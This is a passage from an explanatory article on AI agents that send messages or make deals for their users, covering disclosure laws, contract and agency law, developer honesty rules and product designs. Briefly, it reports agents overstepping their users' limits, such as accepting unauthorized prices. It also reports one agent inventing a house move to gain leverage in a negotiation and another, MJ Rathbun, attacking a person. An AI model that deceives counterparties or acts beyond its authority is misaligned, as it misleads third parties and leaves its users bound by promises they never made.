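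According to Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*, the law gives private individuals, including buyers, no right to sue, though plaintiffs might try suing under California's unfair competition law.

The law is narrow partly because of objections to an earlier, broader version of the bill. The digital rights group EFF argued that bots often carry the speech of real people, which the US Constitution protects. It also expected that a general duty to label bots would lead to demands for proof that a person controlled each account, which would threaten anonymity. That concern is much stronger for an anonymous political account than for Owen, whose agent already uses his name. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), which would have amended the law, stalled in committee in August 2025.

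Newer state laws mostly protect people from chatbots they chose to talk to. Washington's companion chatbot law makes companies remind users every three hours that they are talking to a machine, according to Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026). The Hawaii Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026), signed on July 14, covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship with a user. Ruth isn't the user of Owen's agent, so neither law would help her.

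Maine's law comes a little closer to covering this case. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026) lists it as requiring disclosure to consumers who interact with AI, and the law's title refers to consumer transactions. It could plausibly cover a shop's sales agent, but it doesn't obviously cover a private person selling one keyboard. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI*, state lawmakers were only beginning to turn to agents at the end of 2025.

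### Who has to honor a low price

A message can still create a contract if it isn't labeled as coming from an AI agent. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond "without review or action by an individual", in the Texas Legislature's wording. An agent that sends unreviewed messages fits this definition well, although the act predates ChatGPT by more than twenty years.

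Section 14 of the model law covers contracts made by such programs. Under the version in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, and an electronic agent and a person can form one too. So a user can't escape a deal just by showing that he never read the messages. But the section only establishes that a contract can form this way. Ordinary law determines its terms, and a court would still have to decide whether the user is responsible for what the agent agreed to.

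Agency law, the law on people who act for others, offers two main grounds for holding the user to the deal. *Actual authority* covers what the user actually allowed, while *apparent authority* depends on what the user led the other side to believe. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* explains apparent authority using the example of a customer-service chatbot that offered an unauthorized discount. The owner refunded the customer's deposit and canceled the order, so no court had to decide.

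Agency law doesn't fit software perfectly. The standard US summary of that law requires an agent to be a person with legal capacity, according to *Delegating to Machines*, a set of conference slides. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that courts will instead ask whether the person or company that deployed the AI authorized its actions.

Robb lives in Toronto, so these US rules don't govern his sale. Suppose Dana, a seller in Boston, gives her agent broad permission to sell a keyboard worth $80. She expects the agent to check with her before it accepts an offer, but it accepts $50 without asking. She may have given it actual authority through her settings, even if she didn't realize it. If she hadn't, the buyer could point out that her account had listed the keyboard and accepted his offer.

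The buyer thought he was dealing with Dana, so he had no belief about an agent's authority. That probably makes little difference, because contract law generally goes by how a reasonable person would understand the words, and a reasonable person would have understood these as her acceptance. If she refuses to hand over the keyboard, he could probably claim the $30 he would have saved, though few people would go to court for that.

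If Dana had told the agent never to go below $70, it would have had no actual authority to accept $50. But the buyer couldn't see her instruction, and a limit that the other side doesn't know about usually doesn't protect the person who set it. The result could change if the agent had accepted $1, because a buyer can't reasonably rely on a price that is plainly a mistake. It would also change if the first message had said, "I'm an AI agent for Dana, and she has to confirm any sale." The buyer would then know that the agent couldn't complete a sale on its own, and couldn't claim to have been promised the keyboard. Disclosure can protect the sender as well as the recipient, provided it describes the agent's authority and doesn't just mention AI.

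Dana might have another option. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests that users may be able to cancel an agent's transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. This rule gives companies a legal reason to build in confirmation prompts, and they can't avoid it through their terms of service. However, it may not help Dana much, because Dana's own agent made the mistake. The model law's provision on errors is written for a person who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, such as a shopper who orders 100 keyboards instead of ten from an automated store.

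If she learns about the $50 price and still hands over the keyboard, she has probably *ratified* the deal, which means she approved it afterwards and can't object that the agent lacked authority. None of these results is certain, since the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* lists both authority and ratification among the questions that agents raise for lawyers.

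Most messages between friends don't create a contract. Ruth can't sue Owen over the missing dessert. If his agent accepts an invitation he doesn't want, he can cancel without owing her anything, but he will look like someone who breaks promises, even though the agent made the promise.

### What developers tell their models about outsiders

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer scientists have thought carefully about how an agent can do what its user wants, but have paid less attention to the people it deals with. Developers' rules for their models partly fill this gap.

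Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 and used in training Claude, Claude should basically never lie to or deceive anyone it interacts with, even with white lies. The constitution's standards for professional conduct also rule out deceiving third parties on behalf of the people Claude works for. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side but not represent that side's interests. If someone sincerely asks whether they are talking to an AI, Claude should never deny it.

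An agent that followed these rules could bargain hard for Dana but couldn't invent a rival buyer. Nor could it invent a house move, as Alé's agent did in Anthropic's market in December 2025, a month before Anthropic published the constitution. But a duty not to deny being an AI is weaker than a duty to volunteer it. Ruth has no reason to ask Owen whether he is software, and if she did, she would probably be joking. The general ban on creating false impressions might still apply to a first-person message about her mother, since it implies that Owen was thinking of her.

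The constitution's guidance on confirmation mainly covers destructive actions. Under it, Claude should avoid needless interruptions during long tasks, but a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. A kind message isn't destructive in any ordinary sense, so this guidance gives the agent little reason to check with Owen before writing to Ruth.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revises often. In the 2025 versions, the default honesty rule was that the assistant shouldn't mislead the user. On that wording alone, a dot could be completely honest with Owen while giving Ruth a false impression. Under the late 2025 versions, models were also supposed to stay within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user and take care over side effects, especially ones that are hard to reverse. A sent message is hard to reverse, so this could support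 asking before sending one. But the purpose of asking would be to keep the agent within the user's wishes, and Owen had already instructed the agent, through a standing rule, to accept.

These documents describe how companies want their models to behave, and models don't always comply. They also leave much of the recipient's experience to the product's design. Even if every sentence the model writes is honest, Ruth will still think Owen wrote the message if the app sends it from his account without a label.

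### Four ways to build it

A product can inform the recipient by labeling each message or giving the agent its own name or address. It can also give the sender more control by asking them to approve only sensitive messages or letting them read a log afterwards.

| Design | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Label on each message | The recipient's knowledge of who is writing | The disclosure penalty, perhaps repeatedly; people may stop noticing labels |
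| Separate name or address | That knowledge, and the meaning of messages from the sender's own account | Recipients may ignore the agent or treat it worse |
| Approval for sensitive messages only | The sender's money, secrets and important promises | Some interruptions; harmless-looking messages still go out unread |
| Log read afterwards | The sender's ability to correct mistakes and keep promises | Help can come too late; many people won't read it |

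A label's usefulness depends on its wording. "Written with AI" could mean that AI corrected Owen's spelling or that it wrote a message he has never seen. "Sent by Owen's AI agent; he hasn't read this" gives Ruth the information she needs, but it is a cold way to end a note about her mother.

Notices can also become so common that people stop seeing them, just as users stop reading approval requests. The European Commission warns of this "banner blindness".

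Giving an agent its own address, rather than only labeling its messages, can help people trust the messages its user writes himself. If Owen's agent always writes as "Owen's AI agent", his friends can still assume that he wrote the messages from his own account. They wouldn't have to discount all his kind messages because some came from software. The benefit disappears if he also lets the agent use his personal account, so his friends have to trust him not to.

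The name has to identify the owner as well as the agent. MJ Rathbun had its own name and accounts when it attacked Scott Shambaugh, but he couldn't find out who was running it. The European Commission suggests that digital identity wallets could store certificates verifying an agent's identity and what it is allowed to do. A buyer could then check that an agent represents Dana and has permission to sell for $50. This is probably more checking than most people want for a secondhand keyboard, but it could make sense for renting a flat.

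Recipients may also bargain harder with an agent that is labeled as AI or has a separate name. In the experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, players bargained harder with people who were labeled as AI.

Requiring users to approve sensitive messages is closest to what the main products already do. It works well when the company and the recipient agree on what is sensitive. They will often agree about a home address but not about an apology. A better rule would also require approval before the agent makes a promise, claims to know where its user is, or writes about illness or grief. Even then, the value of approval depends on how carefully the user reads the message.

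The log is the easiest design for the sender because no message has to wait for him, but it doesn't reduce his reading time. If an agent sends 40 messages a day and each takes ten seconds to read, Owen needs almost seven minutes whether he reads them before or after they go out, and he is more likely to skip them afterwards. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) questions more broadly whether monitoring can work for agents that act at unprecedented speed and scale. A short daily list of promises and personal news, like the reminder a secretary would have given Owen, would take a few seconds to read and be more useful than a complete record.

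Logs can also settle disputes, since they may show that a user authorized a purchase, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. This helps the company and sometimes the buyer, but it may hurt a user who tapped "always allow" without reading what it covered.

The evidence on these designs is mostly indirect. The disclosure experiments varied what recipients knew, and the incident studies show how approval fails, but neither compares the designs in ongoing relationships. A good test would give pairs of friends agents with different designs for several months, then measure missed promises and what each friend thinks of the other. For now, a separate name combined with a short list of promises looks like the best choice for routine arrangements, though Owen would still do better to write to Ruth about her mother himself.

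### Whether labels punish honesty

The main objection to labels is that people who honestly disclose their use of AI lose trust, while a neighbor who pastes in a chatbot's thank-you note and says nothing gets credit for writing it. Voluntary labeling can therefore encourage people to hide their use of AI.

Putting the duty on providers solves part of this problem. If every agent from a large company identifies itself automatically, users can't gain by switching the label off, and the label no longer reflects how honest each user is. But a determined user can still copy the text into an ordinary email or build an agent from open-source parts. The AI Act's disclosure duties cover open-source systems, but they don't apply to makers of components that aren't AI systems themselves, and regulators may find it hard to trace a private user who assembles the parts at home.

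Another reply is that some of the penalty is fair. If Ruth thinks better of Owen because she believes he remembered her mother's operation, a label removes credit he hadn't earned. That argument is convincing when an agent sends a message under a standing rule, but much weaker when a dyslexic writer has worked on a note for an hour. A more specific label, such as "Owen wrote this, and AI corrected the spelling", would be fairer. The software's records could confirm part of that label, but not that Owen meant what he wrote.

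The EU's exemption for reviewed messages lets honest users avoid the label by reading a message properly and sending it themselves. This encourages people to do what would have kept Owen out of trouble. It also means that the neighbor's pasted thank-you note needs no label as long as he has read it. Article 50(1) therefore protects Ruth from mistaking an agent for a friend, but it doesn't require a friend to tell her that a chatbot wrote his note.
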